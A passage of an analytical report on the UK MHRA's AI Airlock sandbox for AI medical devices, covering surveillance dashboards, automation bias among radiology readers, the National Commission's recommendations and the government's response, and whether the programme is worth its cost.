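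Luis and colleagues found four alarms across the two tools, including one for an increase in reports of a mass in the middle of the chest. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tools covered 40 findings between them, with one chart for increases and another for decreases in each finding, there would be 80 charts and about four false alarms. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alarms may be due to chance.

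Glasgow has no final results for inputs or outputs because the platform kept the raw data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted them too late. Manufacturers must keep their surveillance documents for at least ten years, so a company that relied on a dashboard like this would have to save its results before the raw data were deleted.

### Was there over-reliance in Glasgow?

The MHRA's pilot report said the study had identified "a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital and listed fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience among the contributing factors. In a blog post the same month, the agency repeated that monitoring could detect clinicians becoming over-reliant. The final analysis doesn't support such firm claims.

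The published model implies that agreement with the AI in Glasgow rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, or from roughly 13 of 18 X-rays to 15, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.02). But when the researchers charted each person separately, only one reader showed a clear upward trend, another increasingly disagreed with the AI, and nobody crossed the alarm limit. The researchers also modelled all four readers as changing at the same rate, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

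The causes are even less clear. Glasgow's readers were trainees who fitted the work around clinical duties, sometimes at night, while most of those in Leeds were experienced radiographers working office hours. Fatigue or inexperience could explain the difference, but the study didn't measure the effect of either, and with only two sites it can't separate them from other differences between the hospitals.

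Rising agreement may not be a bad sign, because a trainee who starts out suspicious of a good tool should agree with it more over time. Luis and colleagues suggest "evolving automation bias" in their abstract, but say in the paper that they can't distinguish bias from justified trust.

Suppose an AI reads 100 X-rays and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. A careful reader who accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones agrees with the AI 90% of the time. An inattentive reader who accepts 82 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones has the same agreement rate.

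A further test would have to count how many of the AI's wrong answers people accept. The Glasgow study could provide a rough version, because every X-ray had a radiologist's report that the readers didn't see. Researchers could use those reports, or better still a panel of consultants, to identify the AI's errors. If staff accepted more of these errors in later sessions, that would be good evidence of automation bias. If they accepted more of its correct answers and no more errors, they were learning when to trust it.

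A set of 180 X-rays may contain too few natural errors to answer the question, so a new study should add some deliberately. It should also ask staff for their own opinion on some X-rays before showing them the AI's, to measure how often the AI changes their minds. The concern is reasonable even though the Glasgow result is weak, because an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, cited by Luis and colleagues, found that AI suggestions can influence how radiologists read images.

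The LungIMPACT randomised trial used AI on more than 90,000 chest X-rays in the NHS, mainly to study how prioritising X-rays with AI affected patients' route through care. A trial of that size that also checked staff behaviour could show whether people become less careful when AI is in live use.

### When human review weakens

Makers often rely on a clinician to catch an AI's mistakes. After phase two, the MHRA concluded that makers shouldn't treat clinician review as a fixed safeguard, because people tend to check a reliable product less closely over time. It cited TORTUS, whose notes contained about 11 unsupported statements per 1,000.

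If a tool makes 11 errors per 1,000 items, reviewers who catch 90% of them miss about one. If they become less careful and catch only half, they miss five or six. That is as many as they would miss with a tool that made 55 errors per 1,000 if they still caught 90%, so less careful review can cancel out a fivefold improvement in the AI. The improvement may itself make reviewers less careful, because someone who sees an error once in every 90 items has little reason to expect one in the next.

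The MHRA's conclusion is still mostly a prediction. The agency based it on what workshop participants expected, and neither phase of the Airlock measured how many errors reviewers caught at the start and again months later.

At the MHRA's February 2026 workshop on updates and surveillance, participants suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback from users. The phase two report adds edit depth, or how much clinicians change the AI's text. The software can record these measures automatically, but they are ambiguous in the same way as agreement. A doctor may review notes faster because of practice, and edit them less because the notes have improved.

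Extreme values are easier to interpret, since someone who approves a 600-word note in five seconds can't have read it. For less obvious cases, a hospital could give staff a training set with 40 planted errors and repeat the exercise every few months with new examples. Forty errors are enough to distinguish people who catch 90% from people who catch half. Checking a sample of approved notes would be more realistic but much slower, because even careless reviewers would leave only five or six errors in every 1,000 items.

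Hospitals should be careful about using such measures to judge individuals. Participants attributed over-reliance to the system, the workplace and time pressure rather than to particular people. Doctors who know that managers are counting their edits can also make unnecessary edits.

Even with careless reviewers, a tool may do better than people working without it. If doctors working alone made 15 errors per 1,000 items, the tool in the example would still leave fewer than half as many. The MHRA regards current practice as the relevant comparison. But the comparison has to include how serious the errors are, because one wrong dose can matter more than ten misspelt names. It should also account for repetition, because doctors' slips vary from person to person, while a fault in an AI tool can recur in every hospital that uses the same version.

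### Setting an alert threshold

One suggestion at the March 2025 workshop was to investigate any change of 5%, but a change of that size can matter more for some measures than for others. If a tool's detection rate falls from 95% to 90%, it misses twice as many cancers, whereas a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of patients over 60 may do no harm.

As with tests of planned updates, it makes more sense to start from the largest decline that clinicians could accept. Participants also proposed two levels of alert, with a small change prompting closer monitoring and a larger one prompting action. This works well for slow declines, because a hospital can start checking while the evidence is still weak, without switching off a useful tool every time the figures dip. The action level has to leave enough time to prevent harm.

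With enough data, almost any change becomes statistically detectable. Suppose a tool marks 10.0% of 500,000 X-rays as urgent one year and 10.2% of another 500,000 the next. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 1,000. But the tool would be marking only two more X-rays per 1,000 as urgent, which hardly matters to radiologists if it still finds the same share of truly urgent cases.

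A reassuring average can also hide a serious problem. Here a hospital group requires its tool to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs:

| Type of X-ray | Collapsed lungs | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Taken in the X-ray department | 900 | 846 (94%) |
| Taken at the bedside | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 906 (90.6%) |

The tool passes overall but misses four in ten cases at the bedside, where patients are often too ill to move. A separate threshold for bedside X-rays would reveal this. The MHRA recommends monitoring subgroups where the differences matter clinically, as with skin colour for DeepX AI. But makers can't monitor every group. With 20 groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, they should expect about one false alarm at every check. Workshop participants also warned that hospitals' demographic records are often incomplete, so some groups may be impossible to track.

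### Who should act on an alert?

The maker has final legal responsibility for surveillance. If it finds a risk that compromises a device's safety or performance, it must act as soon as possible and tell its Approved Body, which then considers whether the certificate is affected. But the maker can't retrain a hospital's staff or repair its scanner. At the workshop, makers and hospitals each complained that the other didn't engage enough after a product was installed.

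The MHRA hasn't set out a full division of work. A sensible one would depend on the likely cause:

| Alert | First check | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| More badly positioned X-rays | Equipment and staff training | Hospital |
| Staff accept nearly every result | Whether they catch known errors | Hospital |
| The AI reports a finding much more often | Whether patients or scanners have changed, then the software | Hospital and maker together |
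| The same fault appears at several sites | The software version they share | Maker, which reports it to the MHRA if it qualifies |
| The maker doesn't respond to a safety problem | The maker's records and risk assessment | MHRA |

The workshop participants thought hospital managers could handle some alerts about whether staff and AI agree, without reporting them to the MHRA. They suggested that problems with the standard of care might go to the Care Quality Commission.

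Some hospitals already do much of this work. Luis and colleagues describe a programme at the Mayo Clinic in the United States with daily, weekly and annual checks on how staff use radiology AI, how it fails and whether its data have changed. Stanford has made monitoring part of its formal governance, and the diagnostics company Unilabs tracks how its readers interact with AI. Smaller hospitals may lack the specialists to do this, which is the best argument for a shared service like FAMOS. Newton's Tree still has to show that its service catches real faults. It could deliberately introduce faults, such as blurring a batch of test X-rays, and measure how long the dashboard takes to raise an alarm.

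A shared dashboard also makes it easy for everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with an alert. The hospital and the maker should agree before installation who will investigate each type of alert, how quickly, and who can switch the tool off. Workshop participants were interested in a standard that would write such cooperation into contracts. NHS safety standards already require both sides to manage clinical risks, and compliance is a legal duty, but the law specifies no powers to enforce it. A contract would give the hospital a way to hold the maker to its promises.

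## How sandbox findings become rules and guidance

After phase two, the MHRA concluded that makers shouldn't rely on clinicians to keep catching an AI tool's mistakes. Makers can still do so, because an AI Airlock finding has no legal force. The MHRA would have to put this finding into guidance to change how people interpret the existing rules, and ministers would have to put it into law to make it binding.

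### From a test result to a rule

A finding can pass through five stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Result | How a finding can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case study | The candidate | Evidence about one product | The test is too small or too specific to support a general rule |
| Programme report | The MHRA | Recommendations | No policy team takes them up |
| National Commission | Its members | Advice to the MHRA and ministers | The commission leaves the point out or makes it vaguer |
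| Government response | Ministers | A commitment | The commitment has no date or money |
| Guidance or law | The MHRA for guidance, ministers and Parliament for law | A reading of the existing rules, or a new duty | Drafting and consultation drag on |

Guidance is quicker to produce than rules because the MHRA can write it alone. Suppose the agency advised makers of clinical question-answering tools to check for omissions whenever they tightened their controls on hallucinations. A maker could use a different method if it showed that its product still met the legal requirements, but most would follow the advice because their Approved Body would expect it.

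Guidance can't override the law. For example, the MHRA couldn't use it to excuse manufacturers from notifying their Approved Body of significant changes, so predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) need legislation. Ministers can change the device rules through regulations under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. They normally have to consult first, and both Houses of Parliament then approve or reject the text but can't amend it.

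A finding can also skip stages. The MHRA published its guidance on AI note-taking tools in July 2026, two months before the commission reported. Phase three's findings will probably bypass the commission too, because it has already delivered its recommendations. The MHRA expects these findings to inform its guidance and policy directly. This route is shorter, but the MHRA alone decides which of its own programme's findings matter.

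### Who advised the government, and on what evidence

The commission has no statutory powers, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* page. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is a hospital doctor who also heads a research centre on the regulation of AI and digital health. The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner, according to the UK government's launch announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. The commission's members were AI specialists, clinicians and regulators, and four expert working groups supported them.

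The commission asked the public and the health sector for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026, and received 761 responses. The health technology news site HTN reported in *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. About 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. The commission also held public discussions, ran surveys and met professional and industry groups.

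People who answer a call for evidence usually have a strong interest in the subject, so the 73% figure doesn't show what doctors or patients in general think. It also measures opinion, whereas some of AI Airlock's evidence, which covers only eleven products, shows how software behaved in tests.

The MHRA shared phase two's recommendations with the commission. Their influence is hard to judge because the two bodies were hearing similar points. For example, respondents to the call for evidence raised the need for human oversight, so the commission would probably have addressed it without the Airlock.

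The commission's independence is also open to some question. The MHRA created it, and one of its recommendations was to give the MHRA stronger enforcement powers. Advisers to a regulator may be inclined to favour a stronger one, though most respondents also thought the present rules were too weak.

### The main proposals

The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It concluded that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a device's whole life and involve the whole health system, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026).

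Several proposals concern class I devices, whose makers declare their own compliance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission thought this left a limited understanding of many AI products' risks and benefits. The commission suggested that some may need more than self-registration before hospitals use them. It also wanted a clearer legal definition of a medical device.

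These changes could affect at least two Airlock products. TORTUS is a class I device, and NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as class I. Closer oversight would also address the complaint from the Airlock's expert committee that nobody checks the purpose statements of class I devices. But small companies, which made up about three-quarters of the Airlock's applicants, would bear much of the cost. The MHRA will need a way to identify the risky products without sending every class I device to an Approved Body.

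The commission also proposed staged authorisation. According to HTN, makers might gather the evidence for full authorisation by working, under additional risk controls, with healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI. Well-prepared hospitals aren't typical, and a tool that does well in one could do worse elsewhere, so full authorisation should also require results from ordinary hospitals.

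For updates, the commission wanted the MHRA to let makers agree planned changes in advance, which is what a PCCP does.

Other proposals deal with what happens after a hospital buys a tool. Contracts would set out the risk controls that the maker and the hospital each promise to maintain, so that frontline staff don't carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Department of Health and Social Care and its counterparts in the rest of the UK would develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready for a particular product. Providers would also share their own methods and have access to a collection of methods from others.

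This fits the Airlock's evidence well, since participants at its March 2025 workshop were interested in similar contracts.

The commission also recommended more regular reports on how AI devices perform, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme and fines for makers that break the rules. But makers need access to hospital records, which neither reports nor fines will give them.

Finally, the commission recommended using regulatory sandboxes more widely to develop and test good practice and safe ways of introducing AI into care. Testing how to introduce a tool safely would bring AI Airlock much closer to live treatment than it has been, and would require hospitals willing to take part.

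### Reactions to the commission's plans

Published reactions were mostly favourable, although several came from organisations that had helped the commission or that sell AI to the NHS.

Suppliers tended to say that they already do what the recommendations describe. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quoted one supplier as saying that clinicians still review and approve every note before it reaches the record, and that the commission was right to call for this standard. The MHRA's phase two conclusion about clinicians' checks is a good response to that argument.

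Industry also wanted less duplication. Responding to the commission's earlier findings in June, the trade association techUK asked for a single point of entry to the regulators and for one assessment to count across the NHS. Without a shared assessment, a company selling the same tool to 30 hospital trusts might have to answer much the same safety questions 30 times. The commission recommended predictable ways for developers to consult regulators early, but early advice wouldn't remove this repetition.

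In *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the Health Research Authority said it had asked for more clarity on when work with AI counts as research. Staged authorisation makes the question urgent, because a hospital that uses a partly proven tool on patients and studies the results is treating people and gathering evidence at the same time. The study may need ethical review before it starts if it counts as research, but patients may lose some of the protection that research rules provide if it doesn't.

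In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) welcomed a recommendation to give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people use equipment in real working conditions. Such guidance could cover automation bias and the gradual weakening of human review.

The commission heard from patients and clinicians mainly through its own research. Patients told it they wanted to know when AI was used in their care, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), Denniston and Hughes wrote that people had consistently stressed human contact and human oversight. They added that healthcare staff would welcome AI's help with routine tasks that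 keep them from patients.

*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argued that regulating AI or innovating with it is a false choice, because much innovation depends on trustworthy institutions. That is often true, since a hospital is more likely to buy a tool if it trusts whoever checked it. But there is sometimes a trade-off. For example, requiring outside assessment of more class I products would delay some good ones.

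The most substantial criticism reported by Healthcare Management was that the commission had left out product liability law, which lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. The main statute dates from 1987, and it isn't clear that it covers software supplied without a physical product. If an AI tool missed a tumour and the radiologist accepted its result, the patient could sue the hospital for negligence but might find it much harder to claim against the maker. The commission did recommend that the health department bring organisations together to make sure patients have access to redress. That could improve how the NHS handles complaints and compensation, but it wouldn't by itself settle what the maker owes.

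### What the government accepted

Ministers accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, 26 days after the commission published them. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out first steps for every recommendation, and the government identified ten priority areas.

The MHRA has made the firmest commitments. It promised to publish draft guidance on updates by December 2026 and to consult in 2027 on how to decide whether an AI product is a medical device and which risk class it belongs in. That consultation was the commission's first recommendation. The full timetable, due by spring 2027, will also list who is responsible for each of the 44 recommendations.

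Other commitments are worded more loosely. The government will "explore" staged authorisation, which it could do without changing anything, and will work with partners across the health system to improve redress and involve patients more in decisions. These commitments will be easier to judge once the timetable gives them dates and names.

The MHRA gave no funding figures for the commitments it listed in October, and the £3.6 million pays only for the sandbox. It doesn't cover the remaining work of drafting the guidance, running the consultation and checking more class I products.

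The government's response to earlier recommendations suggests some caution. In November 2022, the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that advised the government on new technology, published recommendations on AI medical devices. The government's reply, *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, came more than two years later and accepted only "in principle" that the MHRA should have a long-term funding commitment for this work. According to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025), the MHRA was expanding its AI capacity "within existing resources". The three-year Airlock award goes some way towards the long-term funding the council wanted, but only for one programme.

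In its 2025 reply, the government also supported rules covering a product's whole life and a "legislatively light" framework built mostly on standards and guidance. So it had accepted the general direction of the commission's report 18 months before the report came out. This time it improved by replying much faster and setting some early deadlines.

### What has happened to the Airlock's recommendations

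The table covers eight subjects that needed clearer rules or guidance, according to the pilot or phase two. It is based on what the MHRA and the government had announced by early December 2026.

| Subject | Round | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Checking artificial test data | Pilot | No new guidance announced |
| Managing the risk of hallucinations | Pilot | July 2026 guidance deals with unintended output from note-taking tools, but nothing general has followed |
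| Explaining AI output | Pilot | The government accepted the commission's call for more transparency, with no new guidance yet |
| Updates agreed in advance | Phase two | Draft regulations published in May 2026, draft guidance due in December |
| Deciding when software is a device | Phase two | Guidance on note-taking tools published in July 2026, wider consultation due in 2027 |
| Measuring the accuracy of AI-powered IVDs | Phase two | No new guidance announced |
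| Limits of human review | Phase two | The government accepted the commission's call for human factors guidance, which is still to come |
| Monitoring devices in use | Both | General rules in force since June 2025, methods for AI to be tested in phase three |

Only one subject has led to its own finished guidance, which covers a single type of product. Another has reached draft legislation.

The sandbox did not prompt the MHRA's work on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) or AI note-taking tools. The agency published principles for PCCPs with the American and Canadian regulators in October 2023, before AI Airlock existed. It named AI note-taking tools as an urgent subject for interim guidance when it set up the commission in September 2025, before TORTUS AI had started testing. Similarly, the surveillance rules date from 2024, before the pilot had reported any findings, and the three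 regulators published principles on transparency in June that year.

The Airlock may still have influenced the details of the July guidance, which covers almost exactly the question that TORTUS AI studied, whether unintended output can change a product's intended purpose. The MHRA had discussed this question with the company for months, which presumably improved the guidance.

The subjects that have progressed most are ones the government was already working on. Two of the newer ones, artificial test data and accuracy measures for IVDs, have progressed least, partly because phase two's report came out only in May 2026. But the pilot reported in October 2025, and there is still no official guidance on how a company testing its product on artificial radiology reports can show that they are realistic. Recommendations seem much harder to turn into rules or guidance when no existing policy project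 supports them.

The draft guidance on changes will be a better test of the Airlock's influence than anything published so far. The PCCP principles already cover the basics, such as describing planned changes and testing them. The Airlock raised harder problems, including what a maker should do when a supplier retires the language model inside its device, and how to stop a series of small declines in performance from adding up to a large one. If the guidance addresses these problems with worked examples, the sandbox has probably helped, because the MHRA could have restated the general principles without testing any products.

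### The 2030 Strategy and a new AI centre

The MHRA (2026) published its strategy to 2030 on 14 October. For medical devices, the agency plans more adaptable rules for AI, better data on devices and easier ways to trace them. It also plans an MHRA Centre for AI and Digital Health.

The centre could help AI Airlock by taking long-term responsibility for neglected recommendations. A sandbox team can now finish a project, publish a recommendation and move on to the next group of products. A centre with its own policy staff could keep a list of unanswered questions, assign each one to somebody and commission further tests where the evidence is weak. For artificial data, it might ask a university to repeat Philips's comparison of real and artificial reports with more than two radiologists. For this to work, the centre will need enough staff and the authority to write guidance, not just make recommendations.

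Better device data would also help. If hospitals recorded which version of a tool read each X-ray, a maker could tell whether a rise in missed tumours began with an update. Without those records, the maker might know only roughly when results got worse.

The agency has also formed partnerships with NHS London and with Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), a government news release. The release describes the partnerships as complementing the Airlock. They could provide phase three with hospitals that can test a monitoring method on current patients over many months, which the first two rounds often lacked.

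### Working with the American regulator

In June 2026, the MHRA and the FDA announced the MHRA-FDA Pioneer Programme, under which each agency will have an official to liaise with the other. The two agencies will exchange scientific knowledge and coordinate on new problems, including AI, but will continue to make separate decisions. In October, the MHRA was recruiting its liaison officer, to be based in Washington. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that officials from both countries discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston that month.

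An Airlock finding has no official standing in the United States, though the new liaison officers could pass it on. If the UK and US regulators accepted the same evidence that a new language model was safe to install, a developer could run one study instead of two.

The MHRA's strategy includes plans to rely more on the decisions of trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, and this cooperation also limits how far the MHRA can go alone. For example, the MHRA could draw on Philips's tests and require every maker that uses a language model as a judge to publish how many planted errors the judge catches. If the FDA didn't require this too, a company could get its product approved in the United States first and then use the quicker route into Britain. To prevent that, the MHRA would have to persuade the FDA to adopt the requirement or apply it to products on the quicker route as well, which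 would slow that route.

This problem affects the Airlock's work on surveillance less. A device approved in the United States may arrive in Britain with much of its assessment already done, but British hospitals will still use it on different patients, with different scanners and staff. As the MHRA relies more on foreign approvals, it will have more need to find out how the approved devices perform in the NHS.

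## Judging whether the programme is worth its cost

The value of the AI Airlock depends on what regulators, companies and hospitals do with its findings, because the programme itself doesn't approve products or treat patients. It could succeed in four ways, and each would need different evidence.

| Aim | Convincing evidence | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better rules | Guidance or law that uses an Airlock finding, after which makers and Approved Bodies agree more often on what the rules require | One finished piece of guidance, on a subject the MHRA was already working on |
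| Faster access to safe products | Less time from application to sale, with no loss of safety | None |
| Regulators who understand AI | Better decisions about AI devices by MHRA staff outside the Airlock team | Evaluators reported learning within the agency, based on feedback |
| Help for participating firms | Participants reach the market or raise money sooner than similar applicants that missed out | Participants reported better knowledge, publicity and credibility |

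Better rules would do the most good because they affect every company with a similar product, while direct help reaches only the few that take part.

Faster access to AI devices would be the hardest result to attribute to the programme. The MHRA says AI Airlock isn't a route to market, so it can speed up access only by making the rules clearer. Other reforms will affect approval times in the same years. Approvals can also speed up because the checks have become weaker. A steady number of incident reports wouldn't rule that out, since the MHRA receives few reports about AI devices.

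In its *Regulation Action Plan progress report* (2026), the UK government already credited the Airlock's multi-year funding with "a clearer, future-ready route to market" for AI devices, although that funding had started only in April and phase three hadn't yet opened for applications.

### What the evaluators found

The MHRA commissioned an independent evaluation of each round. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae interviewed 25 people in 29 sessions, and spoke to each candidate organisation at two points in its project. The team also ran three focus groups with Airlock staff, attended board and committee meetings, and studied feedback from events.

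According to the MHRA's pilot report, participants found the programme open and collaborative and the application process fair. One candidate said that regulators' guidance usually just paraphrases the law, whereas the Airlock was willing to explore the grey areas. Participants wanted more time and more direct contact with experts. One stakeholder complained that some workshops were full of people who didn't contribute.

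The Nottingham team gave feedback so that the MHRA could improve the pilot while it was running. That was useful, but it makes the evaluation a weaker guide to whether the pilot was worth the money. All 25 interviewees were involved in the programme. To find out what difference the programme made, the evaluators would also have needed to follow some of the 35 or so applicants that didn't get in.

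In phase two, the research agency Woodnewton collected evidence through interviews, surveys and observation. In its account of the results, the MHRA reports "consistently strong satisfaction" with how the team ran the programme, but gives neither the scores nor the number of people who answered, so it is hard to judge how much weight the finding deserves.

The complaints are more informative because they are specific. Participants felt rushed by the six-month schedule, and technical experts wanted at least six months for testing alone. Participants also asked for less administration, clearer terminology and a better idea at the start of how much time they would need. Some found the workshops too theoretical or dominated by people who knew a lot about regulation. Others wanted more technical AI experts on the team and more involvement from patients and clinicians.

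Their most consistent concern was that the programme had produced too little clear guidance or policy change. Pilot participants had said that practical public guidance should be its main output. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), a case study of the Airlock, also lists turning lessons into policy among the programme's challenges.

Participant satisfaction doesn't measure the programme's effects on rules or patients, or show whether its findings are right. For example, the pilot's best-known finding, that staff at one hospital relied too heavily on AI, looked much weaker in the final analysis a year later, which no survey of participants could have revealed.

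The product tests don't fill this gap. AutoMedica, for example, ran out of time to study whether SmartGuideline was good value or to compare it with how doctors already look things up. Trainees were overrepresented among the doctors who tried it, so experienced doctors might have used it differently.

### What a product costs

If the Airlock took seven products a year, £1.2 million a year would come to about £171,000 per product. This is an illustration rather than an official figure, and the number of products may well fall as tests get longer. With only three products a year, the figure would be £400,000. On the same basis, the pilot cost about £250,000 for each product that finished, and phase two cost about £143,000.

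A higher cost per test isn't necessarily worse value, because the money is meant to produce better rules. Three long tests that settled how to monitor AI in a hospital would be worth more than seven short ones that ended with a call for further research.

The £171,000 also excludes what participants spend on their own studies and data. The MHRA has published no figures for this spending. If each company had two people working full time on its project for six months, at £80,000 a year each including overheads, that would cost £80,000 per company, or £560,000 for seven. The total for the year would then be nearly £1.8 million, before any spending on data.

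The award equals about 15% of the health department's core funding for device regulation in 2024–25. It could instead pay for 15 people, at £80,000 a post, to write guidance or check class I devices. Participants most want guidance, so this is a serious alternative.

The people writing guidance would still need to know what goes wrong in practice. NHS England's test exposed flaws in its own criteria for replacing a language model, and someone drafting guidance without such a test could easily have missed them. The Airlock is therefore most useful if it gives problems like these to a policy team that has time to solve them.

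Good guidance could repay the programme's cost if it saved 60 companies a year £20,000 each in unnecessary assessments and legal advice. For comparison, phase two alone attracted 51 applications. But if the MHRA drew the wrong lesson and 100 companies each spent £12,000 on a pointless test, that would cancel out the saving.

### Few products, tested by their makers

Eleven products is a small number, and their makers volunteered. Companies that invite a regulator to examine their products are probably more careful than average, and a company that sells a diagnostic tool as clerical software to avoid scrutiny is unlikely to apply.

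This matters much less for finding gaps in the rules, where one good example can be enough, than for judging how common a problem is. The MHRA can't tell from TORTUS AI's results how many other note-taking tools add unsupported statements, or how often. It would need a random sample for that. For example, by checking 100 randomly chosen registered class I software products, it could estimate the share with misleading purpose statements to within about ten percentage points.

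A more serious weakness is that candidates test their own products. But the agency would only need independent repeats of the tests it planned to rely on in guidance. If it set aside £100,000 a year, about 8% of the award, it might be able to pay a university to repeat one or two.

### Closeness and unfair advantage

Regulators who meet a company every week for months may start to see problems from its point of view.

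The Nottingham evaluation noted a tension between guiding candidates and staying critical of them. One stakeholder said the Airlock team and its committee had helped the stakeholder's side stay independent by acting as a "firewall" between it and the companies. That may work for outside organisations, but it doesn't protect the Airlock team's own independence.

The Care Quality Commission faced the same difficulty with its own sandbox. In its 2022 evaluation, quoted in PYMNTS's *Inside the UK's Regulatory Sandbox*, the commission described "a difficult line" between supporting experiments and acting as the regulator, but thought it had balanced the risk.

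There is little sign so far that candidates have had too much influence. The MHRA's conclusion that makers shouldn't rely on clinicians to catch errors creates more work for several candidates. The agency could reduce the risk further by asking staff who haven't worked with a candidate to review any recommendation that would benefit it.

The advantage that participants gain over their competitors would be harder to remove. Pilot candidates reported a higher public profile and greater legitimacy as well as a better understanding of the rules. A hospital choosing between two similar tools might prefer the one advertised as selected by the MHRA, even though selection isn't evidence of safety. According to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence*, badly specified sandboxes can harm competition.

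The MHRA's main response is to publish what it learns, which gives competitors some of the same knowledge, but months later. The agency could narrow the gap by publishing its answers to candidates' questions about the rules as it gives them, with the commercial details removed.

### Findings that age

By early December 2026, 21 months after the pilot's tests ended, there was still no general guidance on hallucinations, and developers had long since moved on from the models in those tests.

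Guidance will stay useful for longer if it focuses on how to test a product, for example with planted errors, and lets makers choose the technology. The MHRA's recommendation to encourage retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is more likely to become outdated, because a better technique may replace RAG.

Publishing faster would also help, although the interim claim about over-reliance shows the risk of publishing early. The MHRA could release short findings within three months of a test, label them as provisional and correct them if the final analysis differs.

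### What other sandboxes have achieved

Some of the most detailed evidence is about the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox for financial technology, which took its first companies in 2016. Researchers disagree about how much the sandbox helps companies.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, used differences in when companies entered the sandbox to estimate its effects. They found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering and were 50% more likely to raise any. Entry also improved their chances of survival and led to more patents.

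*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) matched each sandbox company with another in the same industry founded in the same year. The sandbox companies did better than their matches, but the researchers found no evidence that they did better after entering than before. This suggests the sandbox attracted or selected stronger companies without making them stronger. However, the funding analysis covered only 38 pairs, so it could easily have missed a 15% gain.

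Hellmann and his co-authors found stronger evidence of benefits to other companies. After a company entered the sandbox, more high-growth start-ups appeared in the same industry and they raised more money. This may be because they could copy solutions the regulator had already accepted. For example, a crowdfunding platform agreed with the Financial Conduct Authority that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms could expect to do the same. The sandbox may also have drawn companies from industries that were about to grow anyway.

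The funding gains from the financial sandbox may not transfer to AI Airlock. That sandbox lets companies test products on real customers, whereas a company leaving the Airlock may still need a certificate and has to persuade the NHS to buy its product.

Other makers are more likely to benefit from work they can copy. For example, if the MHRA published a complete predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that an Approved Body had accepted for replacing a language model, other makers could adapt it. The Airlock's case studies don't yet offer this, because they describe approaches that candidates tried but that an Approved Body might not accept.

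The financial studies are also a reason to be careful with larger claims. In *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for views on a new sandbox covering the whole economy. Citing the OECD for both figures, it expected participants to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox, and wrote that sandboxes can speed up time to market by 40%. If the first figure compares participants with other companies, much of the difference may come from which companies were admitted. The second comes from the Financial Conduct Authority's authorisations, and AI Airlock doesn't authorise anything.

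The proposed AI Growth Lab could temporarily suspend a rule to test the effect, which the Airlock can't do. One of DSIT's examples is the law on medical X-rays and CT scans, which requires a registered professional to be responsible for interpreting each image. An AI tool therefore can't report these scans alone, however accurate it is. The Growth Lab could let a hospital try AI-only reporting under supervision, and ministers could make the change permanent if it worked.

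The government has launched an advisory version of the AI Growth Lab that works within existing rules, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The stronger powers depend on the planned Regulating for Growth Bill. The government promised in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that these powers would be ready to use in 2027. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists medicines and medical technology among the possible uses.

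These powers could make it quicker to turn findings into rules, which is where AI Airlock has been weakest. They could also expose patients to products tested under looser rules. DSIT proposed "red lines" that would protect safety provisions from any change, but much of medical device law is about safety, so strict red lines might leave little to experiment with.

Rules are only one of the things that slow the adoption of AI. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* argues that the most significant barriers include missing skills and data that isn't ready to use. Clearer rules from the MHRA won't get a tool into a hospital any sooner if the hospital has nobody to install and monitor it.

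*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three challenges for the Act's decentralised network of sandboxes: building enough capacity, coordinating the work and attracting companies. AI Airlock has had little trouble attracting companies, since phase two received about seven applications for every place. Coordination should be easier with one regulator in charge. But the requests for more technical experts in phase two suggest that the programme also has trouble building enough capacity.

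### Tests for 2029

In its phase two report, the MHRA set three aims for phase three (enhancement, efficiency and effectiveness) but gave no numerical targets. The targets below are illustrative. The MHRA could report on all of them when the award ends in March 2029.

| Question | Possible target |
|---|---|
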